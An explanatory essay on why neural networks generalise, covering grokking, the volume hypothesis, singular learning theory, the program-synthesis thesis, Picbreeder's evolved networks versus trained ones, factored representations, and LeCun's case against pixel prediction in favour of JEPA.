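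Weight decay favours a rule only if the network can implement it with small weights. In the earlier experiments on strings of a's and b's, it counted against the correct LSTM, whose counter needed weights of 127. It favours the trigonometric rule because the network can spread the computation over many small weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that a solution of this type maximises the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong one. A large margin lets the network reach a low loss without large weights.

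Weight decay may not be the only cause of grokking. Thilak and colleagues (2022), cited by Nanda and colleagues, argue that an instability in training can produce grokking without any explicit penalty. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes that a network designed to have less freedom to memorise would skip the memorising stage.

### Guessing the weights instead of training them

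Since image networks do well without weight decay, something else must favour good solutions. Good solutions may just be much more common. Suppose a network has ten weights, each of which can be 0 or 1. If a simple solution needs particular values for only two of them, a quarter of all settings produce it, whereas a complicated solution that needs particular values for all ten has only one setting in 1,024. Someone who picked settings at random and kept the first one that fitted the data would find the simple solution 256 times as often as the complicated one.

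The volume hypothesis says that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up far more of the space than those that don't. If so, gradient descent needs no special bias toward rules, because almost any method that fits the data would find one. Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with "guess and check", which draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training data. They reported that it did about as well as gradient descent on new data and improved as networks became wider (with more neurons per layer), according to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025).

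Peleg and Hein later found problems with how Chiang and colleagues had set up their comparison. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks. Both groups could test only small problems, because the number of guesses needed grows so quickly. If each label from a random network were a coin toss, fitting ten labels would take about a thousand guesses, and fitting a hundred would take about 10³⁰.

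Alexander and colleagues therefore studied a simpler problem that they could analyse mathematically. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from too few measurements, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the table's entries. Their experiments used 15 measurements of a table with 25 entries, so infinitely many tables fitted the measurements. Every row of the true table was a multiple of the same row, a simple pattern that mathematicians call rank one. The network's estimate of the table is a product of weight matrices, and the number of matrices is the network's depth.

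Alexander and colleagues proved that as networks get wider, guess and check ends up doing no better than ignoring the data. The proof covers networks with no nonlinear step and networks with certain symmetric nonlinear steps. As the width grows, the entries of a randomly chosen network's table behave more and more like independent random numbers, so in the limit the measurements give no information about the parts of the table they missed. In Gaussian cases, any remaining advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the table in a two-layer version of this problem. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which gradient descent generalises better than guess and check.

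Depth has the opposite effect. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many of them exaggerates the difference. If every layer doubled the length of vectors in one direction and left those in another unchanged, vectors in the first direction would be 1,024 times as long after ten layers. So a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one. In a deep network, a random guess that fits the measurements is very likely to be right about the rest, and the chance of failure is at most proportional to 1/d, where d is the depth.

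The second theorem assumes that the true table has rank one, which is the pattern that deep products tend towards. If the true table had no such pattern, the same tendency would lead to the wrong answer. The theorem also requires a network with no nonlinear step, and neither theorem gives the width or depth at which its effect becomes noticeable. In small experiments with up to ten layers, guess and check did better with more depth and worse with more width, as predicted. This also held with one nonlinear step, which the theorems don't cover.

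So the volume hypothesis holds for some networks but not others, even in this simple setting. Large language models are both wide and deep, and are far from the cases the theorems cover.

### How much data a complicated solution needs

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes volume more precisely and measures how quickly it shrinks as the data become harder to fit.

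Suppose a network has two weights, and near the best setting its excess loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with an excess loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If w₂ has no effect, the excess loss is w₁², and the settings below ε form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. When ε is small, the strip is much larger than the disc. In general, the volume of settings below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. The disc has a λ of 1, and the strip has a λ of 1/2. A solution in which many weights can change without affecting the output has a low λ.

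With n examples, the data can barely distinguish solutions whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume that matters is therefore about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. Adding this to the total loss on the data gives each solution a score, for which lower is better:

score = n × loss + λ log n

The second term works much like the bits for the model in minimum description length, except that nobody has to write down the weights.

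For example, a simple approximation might have a loss of 0.101 and λ = 10, while a more exact solution might have a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50.

| Examples | Score of the simple approximation | Score of the more exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 170 | 445 |
| 100,000 | 10,215 | 10,576 |
| 527,000 | 53,359 | 53,359 |
| 1,000,000 | 101,138 | 100,691 |

The simple approximation scores better until there are about half a million examples. The change is abrupt because the odds between two solutions depend exponentially on the difference in their scores. The odds are about 65 billion to one in favour of the approximation at 500,000 examples, and nearly two billion to one against it at 550,000.

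Either of the two solutions in this example could be the more general one. A short rule may have a lower λ than a large table, as it probably does in modular addition. But a crude shortcut may also have a lower λ than a correct algorithm, in which case the theory predicts the shortcut until there are enough examples on which it fails.

The formula describes an ideal statistical learner that considers every weight setting at once and credits each according to how well it fits the data. Gradient descent follows a single path, so it may never get near the best-scoring solution, as happens with parity.

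There is still some reason to expect gradient descent to behave similarly. If changing the weights in some direction doesn't affect the output, the loss has no slope in that direction. In the discussion under his essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman argues that training therefore has trouble leaving regions with such directions, and that these regions are the ones with low λ. He presents this as his view of the mechanism, not a theorem.

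### Furman's program-synthesis thesis

The essay, published in January 2026, makes a much broader claim than any of these theories. Furman proposes that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data, and somehow does so efficiently. He defines a program as a solution built from small steps that each use only a few inputs. He says the idea is common among researchers at leading AI companies, and that he aims to gather the evidence for it.

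Solomonoff induction, from the 1960s, is the ideal version of such a search. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A 100-bit program therefore starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 110-bit program. No computer can carry out the full method, and the known approximations take exponentially long.

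Furman's two main examples are modular addition and InceptionV1, an image network that Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. They found a neuron that responds to cars and receives its input from neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Those neurons depend on others that respond to simpler shapes, and the same edge detectors contribute to many different categories. We wouldn't expect a lookup table to reuse parts in this way.

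His indirect evidence includes the random-label experiment. Real photographs have regularities that a fairly short program can capture, so a search for simple programs finds one that also works on new photographs. Random labels have no short explanation, so the same search ends with a long program that amounts to a table. He also notes that separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations. However, networks evolved on the website Picbreeder can draw the same image as a conventionally trained network while representing it very differently inside.

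Modular addition shows that gradient descent can find a program, but not how often it does. Furman acknowledges that such clear results are rare and that most networks look much messier inside, but says researchers may be looking for structure in the wrong terms, like trying to understand a video game by measuring individual transistors.

For example, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network did modular multiplication by turning it into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. With remainders after division by 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, since 9 leaves a remainder of 2 and 27 leaves 6. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. Earlier analyses had suggested that networks used a complicated, less interpretable method with every frequency at once, but when the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by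 size, they saw that the network used only a few frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found trigonometric addition in an image-generating network too.

Mathematicians already knew a short, exact rule for each of these tasks. The thesis is also difficult to refute, because its defenders could explain any failure to find a program by saying that researchers looked for it in the wrong terms.

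Furman says two problems stand in the way of a precise theory. The first is defining what a program is when weights can change continuously. Suppose a network's output is f(x) + s g(x), where g is an extra subroutine and s is a single weight. The network clearly uses the subroutine at s = 1 and doesn't at s = 0, but it is unclear which program it is running at s = 0.01. He hopes singular learning theory can help, because at exactly s = 0 all the weights inside g stop affecting the output.

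The second problem is explaining how small local steps could find a good program when direct searches take exponentially long. Furman suggests that similar programs may lie close together in weight space, with simpler ones on the way to more complicated ones, so training could build a program in stages. That would fit the gradual growth of the trigonometric rule, but he calls the idea speculative.

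### Objections from the essay's readers

A reader named Artemy objected that every network is already a program, and that all networks of one design have the same length if each weight takes the same number of bits. In Artemy's view, how well a network handles new inputs depends on whether it computes a simple function. Furman replied that the effective program inside a network can be much smaller than the network, for instance if many neurons are never active. He also said that two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training, so the function alone can't explain what training finds. The earlier example, in which different values of the weights a and b gave the same product but different gradients, supports this second point.

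Artemy also pointed out that a network's design and the preparation of its data affect how well it generalises, which a universal preference for simple programs doesn't explain. Results from Zhang and colleagues make this a serious objection. Inception and a plain network had similar numbers of weights and both fitted the true training labels perfectly, but their test accuracies were 85.8% and 52.4%. Training Inception on randomly cropped copies of the pictures raised its test accuracy to 89.3%. Another reader noted that simplicity depends on the language used to write programs, so each design could be said to have its own language. But that would leave unexplained why some of these languages suit photographs so much better than others.

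Parity was also raised as an example of a short program that gradient descent can miss. Furman agreed that such programs exist and added pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random. If training could learn them quickly, it could also break much of modern cryptography. The thesis must therefore be limited to simple programs that gradient descent can reach, and without an independent account of which programs those are, it is nearly circular. Another commenter questioned whether the search is efficient, since AI companies have needed exponentially more computing power to keep improving their models.

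A reader with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory had the opposite complaint, that the thesis was too obvious to need an essay. He asked what else networks could be doing, if not finding fairly simple solutions made of reusable parts. But he didn't expect them to find the simplest ones. He guessed that trained networks would resemble living things and evolved programs, which are modular in many ways but also full of fragile and unnecessary connections.

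## Networks with the same output and different insides

Researchers can't easily check whether trained networks mix reusable parts with fragile, unnecessary connections, because they rarely have a tidier solution to the same task for comparison. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found some on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures.

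### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder showed each visitor 15 images. The visitor picked the ones they liked, and the site made 15 new images by randomly changing the networks that had drawn the chosen ones. Visitors could publish an image, and other people could continue breeding from it. Nobody set a target, so someone breeding an egg who noticed it starting to look like a teapot could breed teapots instead.

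Each image comes from its own small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the image. The neurons apply several curves instead of ReLU, and some make regular patterns easy to produce. A bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so anything a network computes from it alone is symmetric. A sine wave produces stripes. The evolutionary algorithm starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection.

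A neuron inside such a network also has an output at every pixel, so researchers can display that output as an image. The image shows everything the neuron does, which is impossible for a language model because nobody could list all its inputs.

### The same skull from gradient descent

One of the bred images is a skull. Kumar and colleagues first rewrote its network in the standard layered form, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. The rewritten network computes the same function, so a design that gradient descent handles well could express the evolved solution. When they trained with the original irregular wiring, all three runs failed to reproduce the skull.

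They then gave the layered network new random weights and trained it to match the skull's colour at every pixel of a 256 × 256 image. Training used squared error and ran for 100,000 steps. They call the method conventional SGD, although each step used every pixel instead of a random batch. The resulting image looked identical to the original.

The hidden neurons of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patchworks of fine detail that has little to do with a skull. The two sides of the picture don't match until the output layer, after 12 layers of asymmetric patterns.

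Next, the researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. One weight in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem around the top of the apple without changing anything else. In the trained copy, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

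### What "fractured" and "entangled" mean

A representation is unified if the network computes each regularity once and reuses the result wherever it applies. It is fractured if the network handles the same regularity separately in different places, as the trained copy does with the two sides of the skull. A representation is factored if features that can vary independently have separate controls, as the evolved apple's stem does. It is entangled if changing one such feature also changes another.

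Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a simpler example, the function y = |x|. Here are two ways to compute it:

unified: y = k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)], with k = 1
entangled: y = a × max(0, x) + c × x, with a = 2 and c = −1

Both formulas are correct for every x. In the unified formula, changing k makes both sides steeper or shallower together. In the entangled one, changing c from −1 to −0.5 raises the slope on the right from 1 to 1.5 but halves the steepness on the left. Making both sides twice as steep requires changing both a and c in the right proportions.

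Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that training a network towards a fixed objective, usually with gradient descent, tends to produce fractured entangled representations. They distinguish their ideal representation from the most compressed one. The shortest network that draws a skull might have no separate control for the mouth, because a single picture contains no information about how mouths move. Minimizing description length could therefore produce a very short solution that is still hard to adapt.

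### From three pictures to large models

Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may have the same problem. The inference needs four premises:

1. The difference between the evolved and trained networks is real, and doesn't depend on how the researchers looked at them.
2. Gradient descent causes it.
3. It also occurs in large models.
4. It harms generalisation, creativity and continual learning, which means learning new things without losing old ones.

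The researchers tested the first premise fairly thoroughly. The trained copy might contain tidy features spread over many neurons, which wouldn't be visible in any single neuron, so they displayed each layer along its main directions of variation. This made the copy look only slightly more orderly. When they changed weights in random combinations, the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways and the copy still lost its structure. Networks that used only ReLU were also disorganised.

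But the comparison covers three images, and the researchers judged the results by eye. Testing the networks by varying their weights also favours the evolved ones. Picbreeder made new images by randomly changing weights, and visitors kept breeding from networks whose changed versions they liked. Breeding therefore selected for networks that do well on something very close to this test, while training did not. Each network also draws only one image and trained on all its pixels, so there were no new inputs for testing whether a tidier network is more accurate.

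The second premise is weaker, because the two skulls have different histories. Symmetry appeared in the evolved skull's ancestors between steps 20 and 36, long before any of them resembled a skull, and later networks inherited it. Gradient descent trained the copy on the finished picture from the start. Kumar and colleagues think the order in which such features appear matters a great deal. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people selecting images along the way. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

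*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images. In one skull network from this rerun, small changes to the weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the altered pictures still resembled skulls. But no weight neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. Breeding without a fixed target may explain some of the original networks' tidiness, and human taste some of the rest, though one skull is weak evidence.

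A network's wiring can also affect its hidden patterns. The evolved and trained skull networks have the same layered design, but the evolved one uses few of the available connections, whereas training could use them all. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring, gave the network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. Many of its hidden patterns were symmetric, although it never matched the original. In another experiment, they repeatedly removed one neuron from each pair that behaved almost identically and trained the rest further. This cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its hidden patterns clearer.

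Do and colleagues also proposed a score, the share of weights that can change without stopping an AI model from recognising the picture. Three standard methods of removing weights scored zero at the same network size, while their own method always scored above zero. The score peaked at a particular number of layers for each image. It is crude because it counts weights that have no effect on the picture.

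Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models comes mostly from pairs of similar tasks. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence, and it could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These pairs are more informative than isolated mistakes because they show that the model has an ability in one setting but fails to use it in another.

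Still, the tasks in a pair may not be equally hard, because replacing words in a sentence conflicts with keeping it grammatical, while a list of numbers has no grammar to preserve. The samples are also tiny, and nobody examined the networks' insides in these tests. Kumar and colleagues cite studies that looked inside other models. One found that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board with a large collection of narrow rules. Another found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates.

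GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that its internal representations could still be fractured, since the network trained to draw the skull also reproduces the image perfectly despite its fractured representations. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis. Only evidence from inside a model could, and no evolved language model exists for comparison.

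The fourth premise has some direct support, but only for continual learning. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on a new pattern over part of their inputs and then back on the original pattern. They then checked how much the networks had forgotten on the inputs left out. For the function |x|, they compared tidy networks built by hand with networks trained from random weights. For pictures, they compared tidy networks from Picbreeder with trained copies. The tidy networks forgot substantially less in both cases. Training new networks to imitate the tidy representations also reduced forgetting.

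This advantage depends on whether the new training suits the representation. Suppose the weight on x inside max(0, x) in the unified formula can change as well as k, and the training examples, all with positive x, require a slope of 2. Small steps of gradient descent raise both weights equally, to about 1.41. The slope on the right becomes 2, but the steepness on the left is only 1.41, so the function is no longer symmetric. Lehman and Stanley saw a similar failure when the new slope was too far from the old one. Their experiments didn't test creativity or accuracy on new kinds of problem.

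### Transformers that separate independent factors

Gradient descent produces factored representations under some conditions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five random processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes produced one of 3 symbols and the other two produced one of 4. The researchers gave each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of symbols its own token. The transformers received only the tokens, with no sign that each one had five parts.

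To predict well, a network has to keep track of the hidden state of each process. If a process has three possible states, their probabilities add up to one, so two numbers describe them. A network that tracks five such processes separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 numbers, while one that tracks all 3⁵ = 243 combinations of their states needs 242. When the processes are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so the shorter description loses nothing. Both descriptions allow equally good predictions, so cross-entropy doesn't favour either.

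Shai and colleagues measured how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's internal numbers. The combined description would have needed 135 dimensions, and the separate one would have needed 10. Training reduced the number the network used from about 100 to 11. The directions for different processes were nearly at right angles, so changing what the network represents about one process hardly affects the others. The five processes used 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so they overlapped slightly.

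The main network had only 120 internal numbers at each position, too few for the combined description, so this limit could have forced it to describe the processes separately. But the results were similar with 480, more than enough for either description.

They then made the separate description inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. A random token gives false information about all five processes at once, so evidence that a token is wrong about one process is also evidence that it is wrong about the others. The best predictor has to track this connection. At every noise level, the network still moved to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. When the noise was strong, it later used more dimensions, which improved its predictions. With a fifth of the tokens replaced, it stayed close to the separate description even though this made its predictions worse.

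Shai and colleagues say that their work gives reason for optimism about representations. It refutes any claim that gradient descent always entangles independent features, but it is weaker evidence about fracture. Three of the five processes were of the same type, so a fully unified network could have used one mechanism for all three. The measurements show where the network stores information about each process, but not whether it reuses a mechanism. The data were also unusually convenient, with a fixed number of cleanly separate parts. Simple recurrent networks gave similar results when they were small, but the pattern was less clear in larger ones.

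### A loss for regular representations

An ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a term that depends on its insides. The name stands for "unified factored organizer", a second network that trains alongside the main one. It is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input down to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The main network minimises

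total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the extra term. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the main network can lower its loss by making its internal patterns more regular. The researchers rescale the patterns first, so that shrinking them doesn't help.

If the autoencoder learned from everything, it would get better at reconstructing irregular patterns, and the pressure on the main network would fade. It therefore learns only from the parts it already reconstructs best. In most experiments, the share it learned from fell to a tenth of the total.

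The researchers first trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. In one version, the autoencoder had to compress a neuron's output at all 65,536 pixels into two numbers. The best of these networks had far more symmetric hidden patterns than an ordinary copy. But results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks shown drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One of them also had many redundant neurons. Kumar and colleagues define fracture partly by redundancy, so regular patterns alone don't make a representation unified.

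In the second experiment, a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97, a close relative of the clock arithmetic described earlier. The answer to x / y is the number from 0 to 96 that gives x when multiplied by y on a clock with 97 hours. For example, 1 / 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which is 1 on that clock. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. The extra loss applied either to neurons or to attention weights, which determine how much information one position takes from another. The autoencoder compressed either one component's values across many problems or a whole layer's values for one problem. The table gives the median number of training steps, over eight runs, before the transformer first got at least 99% of the untrained problems right.

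| What the autoencoder compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One neuron across problems | 48,000 | Only 1 run in 8 succeeded |
| A layer's neurons for one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 runs in 8 succeeded) |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |

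The largest gains are about 12-fold with weight decay and 114-fold without it. These figures overstate the practical benefit somewhat, because each step takes more computation with the second network. The researchers also tuned the extra loss by trial and error, but chose a weight decay at which ordinary training reliably took about 100,000 steps. A different weight decay might have narrowed the gap.

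Some of the gain came from compression itself. The version that compressed a layer's attention weights cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000 even when the autoencoder kept its random starting weights. Letting the autoencoder learn selectively reduced it to 13,000.

All eight ordinary runs, with or without weight decay, also eventually solved the held-out problems. So the extra loss helped the networks reach the general solution much faster, but the experiment doesn't show that it can find solutions ordinary training never finds. The fastest version also needs a fixed slot for every possible problem, so it can't be used for language. Versions that compress a whole layer for one input could scale further, but Sheppard and colleagues tested them only on small networks.

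### Is the optimiser or the loss to blame?

Sheppard and colleagues blame the loss, which they call underspecified because it measures only how well a network fits the data. Thomas (2025) goes further in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, arguing that minimising average error systematically produces fractured, entangled representations, but he offers no experiments. The transformers that separated five processes are a counterexample to his claim about entanglement, since they were trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

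Gradient descent is not a sufficient explanation either. It produced tidier butterfly networks when the loss changed and partly tidy skull networks when the wiring changed, and evolution produced bloated networks when it had a fixed target. The better explanation is that an ordinary loss doesn't determine the representation, which depends instead on the data, the wiring and the history of training. Training on a single skull does little to favor representing symmetry once instead of twice. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two, four, eight or far more skulls to see whether a unified representation eventually appears, but they leave that experiment for later work.

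The amount of data might also explain the mixed evidence from language models. Sheppard and colleagues cite studies that found regular internal structures for days of the week, colours and counting, but also a result that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after prompt changes that didn't affect meaning. They suggest that models may form unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones of topics with little.

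## Predicting words and predicting pixels

Cameras record far more data than people write, yet predicting the next word has produced much more capable models than predicting the next video frame. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, attributes this to what the models have to predict.

### A finite vocabulary and an infinite list

In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) claims that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities". A vocabulary is finite, so a softmax can give every possible next word a probability. Video is continuous and high-dimensional. In a debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun said that nobody can represent a distribution over everything that might happen next, because it is "basically an infinite list of possibilities".

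Suppose a ball hits a post and bounces to −1 or +1 with equal chance. If a network has to name one position q and its loss is squared error, the expected loss is

½(q − 1)² + ½(q + 1)² = q² + 1

The average loss is lowest at q = 0, where the ball never goes. Answering +1 is exactly right half the time but has twice the average loss. A word predictor can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, so a sample from it is always a place where the ball could be.

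A network trained with squared error to predict pixels produces a blurred average like the one described in the first section. Here, that average is a picture with two half-bright balls.

### Models that keep both outcomes

Squared error causes these averages, not the fact that the values are continuous. A network can divide the number line into narrow bins, as the orbit transformer did with its coordinates, and assign a probability of one half each to the bins around −1 and +1. Digital pictures already have bins, since each colour value is usually a whole number from 0 to 255.

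Language models don't list every possible future either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^4,700 passages of 1,000 words. A language model predicts one word at a time, and the probabilities multiply:

p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The same formula works for the roughly 10^473,000 possible colour pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. In the ball example, the model first gives the pixel at −1 a one-half probability of being bright. Once that pixel is known, the model predicts the opposite brightness for the pixel at +1. A model that predicted the two pixels independently would draw two balls a quarter of the time and no ball another quarter.

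In his slides, LeCun also calls probabilistic models intractable for this kind of data. That is true of a model that must add up scores for every possible picture, as softmax does for words, but a model that predicts the picture one value at a time avoids that sum.

*An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos* (Rajasegaran, 2025) describes Toto, a family of video models that use a separate network to turn each frame into discrete tokens and then train a transformer to predict the next token. But in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, Vincent Sitzmann says that a transformer that simply predicts the next pixels soon produces what looks like noise. His group's remedy, Diffusion Forcing, combines next-token prediction with diffusion, the method behind most image generators. Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, so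 different noise can lead to different outcomes.

The literal version of LeCun's argument is therefore wrong, but his claim about efficiency is stronger. When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a step towards simulating the world, LeCun replied that generating pixels to model the world for action was "wasteful", according to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*. A model that must predict every pixel uses some of its capacity on details nobody needs.

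### What reconstruction learns first

For example, suppose pictures of animals differ in background brightness, with a variance of 100, and in ear shape, with a variance of 1. A linear autoencoder that can keep only one number will keep the brightness, because that leaves an error of 1 instead of 100, even though only ear shape helps to tell cats from dogs.

An autoencoder with enough capacity to learn both brightness and ear shape still learns them at very different speeds. In a simple linear model with a learning rate of 0.005, halving the error takes one step for brightness and 138 steps for ear shape.

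Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found the same pattern in real pictures. They ranked the directions in which TinyImageNet pictures vary, from most variance to least. A classifier trained on only the top directions, which together explain 90% of the variation in pixels, got 45% of test pictures right. A classifier trained on only the bottom directions, which explain 20%, got 55% right. The two sets of directions overlap, which is why 90% and 20% add up to more than 100%. Autoencoders learned the top directions first and the bottom ones much more slowly.

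Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution all made the mismatch worse. For pictures without a background, largely the same directions mattered for reconstruction and classification.

The loss also gives little information about which features an autoencoder has learned. The researchers trained pairs of autoencoders on ten categories of photographs and gave one autoencoder in each pair an extra signal from the labels. Two autoencoders could have the same reconstruction error even though a classifier was right about 50% of the time using one's features and almost 90% of the time using the other's.

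Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that an autoencoder trained to predict pixels also learns the useful features eventually, if it has enough capacity. Changing the task can help even when the targets are still pixels. A masked autoencoder fills in hidden patches of a picture, and masking raised accuracy on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. Adding Gaussian noise to the input, however, provably makes no difference in the linear case. The best patch size varied between datasets, and on one collection of handwritten digits most kinds of masking made results worse. The tests covered only classification, and a robot that has to pick up a cup might need details that don't help to name it.

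A later experiment measured how much more data vision needs. Researchers at Meta and New York University, LeCun among them, trained single models on both words and visual data, as The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video* reports. They then worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. The ideal amount of data grew as computation to the power 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. If computation is proportional to the number of weights N times the amount of data, these exponents give

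language data ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) ≈ N^1.13
visual data ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) ≈ N^1.70

The ratio of visual data to language data therefore grows roughly as N^0.57. The researchers calculated that going from 1 billion to 100 billion weights multiplies this ratio by 14, and going from 1 billion to 1 trillion multiplies it by 51. A design that uses only some of its weights for each token roughly halved the difference between the two exponents. These results support the claim that visual prediction takes a lot of resources, but without a comparison to other training targets, they don't show how much of that is due to irrelevant detail.

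There is also a practical case for predicting pixels. animajumdar, who had accepted LeCun's argument before working with video models, writes in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* that predicting every pixel for minutes or hours looks both very hard and unnecessary, but that 10 to 20 seconds seems feasible. Predicting future frames is also a clear task with a target that the model cannot change, an advantage that LeCun's alternative lacks.

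### Predicting a summary

LeCun proposes embedding-space prediction, in a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns each part of the data into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor P then tries to work out the embedding of a missing part y from that of a visible part x:

loss = distance between P(E(x)) and E(y)

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a field of grass. A pixel predictor has to predict where each blade will be, while a JEPA can leave the blades out of its embedding and predict only things like the path of a moving object.

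The disadvantage is that a JEPA can lower its loss by recording that the ball bounced but not which way, which anyone trying to catch it needs to know. If the embedding does include the direction, a single prediction has the same difficulty as before. V-JEPA 2 uses absolute error instead of squared error, so if the outcomes −1 and +1 are equally likely, every prediction between them has the same expected loss. LeCun's full design adds a latent variable, an extra input that stands for whatever x leaves undecided, so that different values give different predictions. The V-JEPA 2 training loss has no such variable.

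### Why the summary can become a constant

In word prediction, the targets come from the text and stay fixed, whereas training a JEPA also changes the encoder that produces the targets. If the encoder E gives the same embedding for every input, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the embeddings are useless. Researchers call this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings still differ but vary in only a few directions.

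Contrastive methods prevent collapse by pushing apart the embeddings of unrelated inputs. LeCun objects that these methods scale very badly as the number of dimensions grows.

V-JEPA 2 uses a second encoder to produce the targets. This encoder's weights are a slowly updated average of the first encoder's weights, and no gradient passes through it, so training can't directly make the targets easier to predict. The constant solution still has a loss of zero, but in practice training doesn't reach it. LeCun acknowledges in his slides that researchers don't completely understand why methods of this kind work.

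VICReg, which LeCun helped to develop, changes the loss by adding two penalties. One rules out a constant embedding by penalising any number in the embedding that varies too little across a batch of inputs. The other discourages dimensional collapse by penalising numbers that vary together.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces these methods with a single extra loss term called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Comparing distributions in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg chooses random directions, projects all the embeddings in a batch onto each one, and compares the distribution of the resulting numbers with a bell curve. SIGReg penalizes a constant embedding because its projections form a single spike instead of a bell curve.

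Part of the case for equal spread comes from linear regression. If someone later fits a weighted sum of the features to noisy labels, the total variance of the fitted weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λ, where λ is the variance of the features in each direction. Two directions with variances of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while 1.9 and 0.1 give 10.5. This is limited support for equal spread, because in ordinary least squares, shrinking a feature makes its weight larger and more variable without changing the predictions. The paper also covers regression with a penalty on large weights and methods that average over nearby examples, where the scale of the features does matter.

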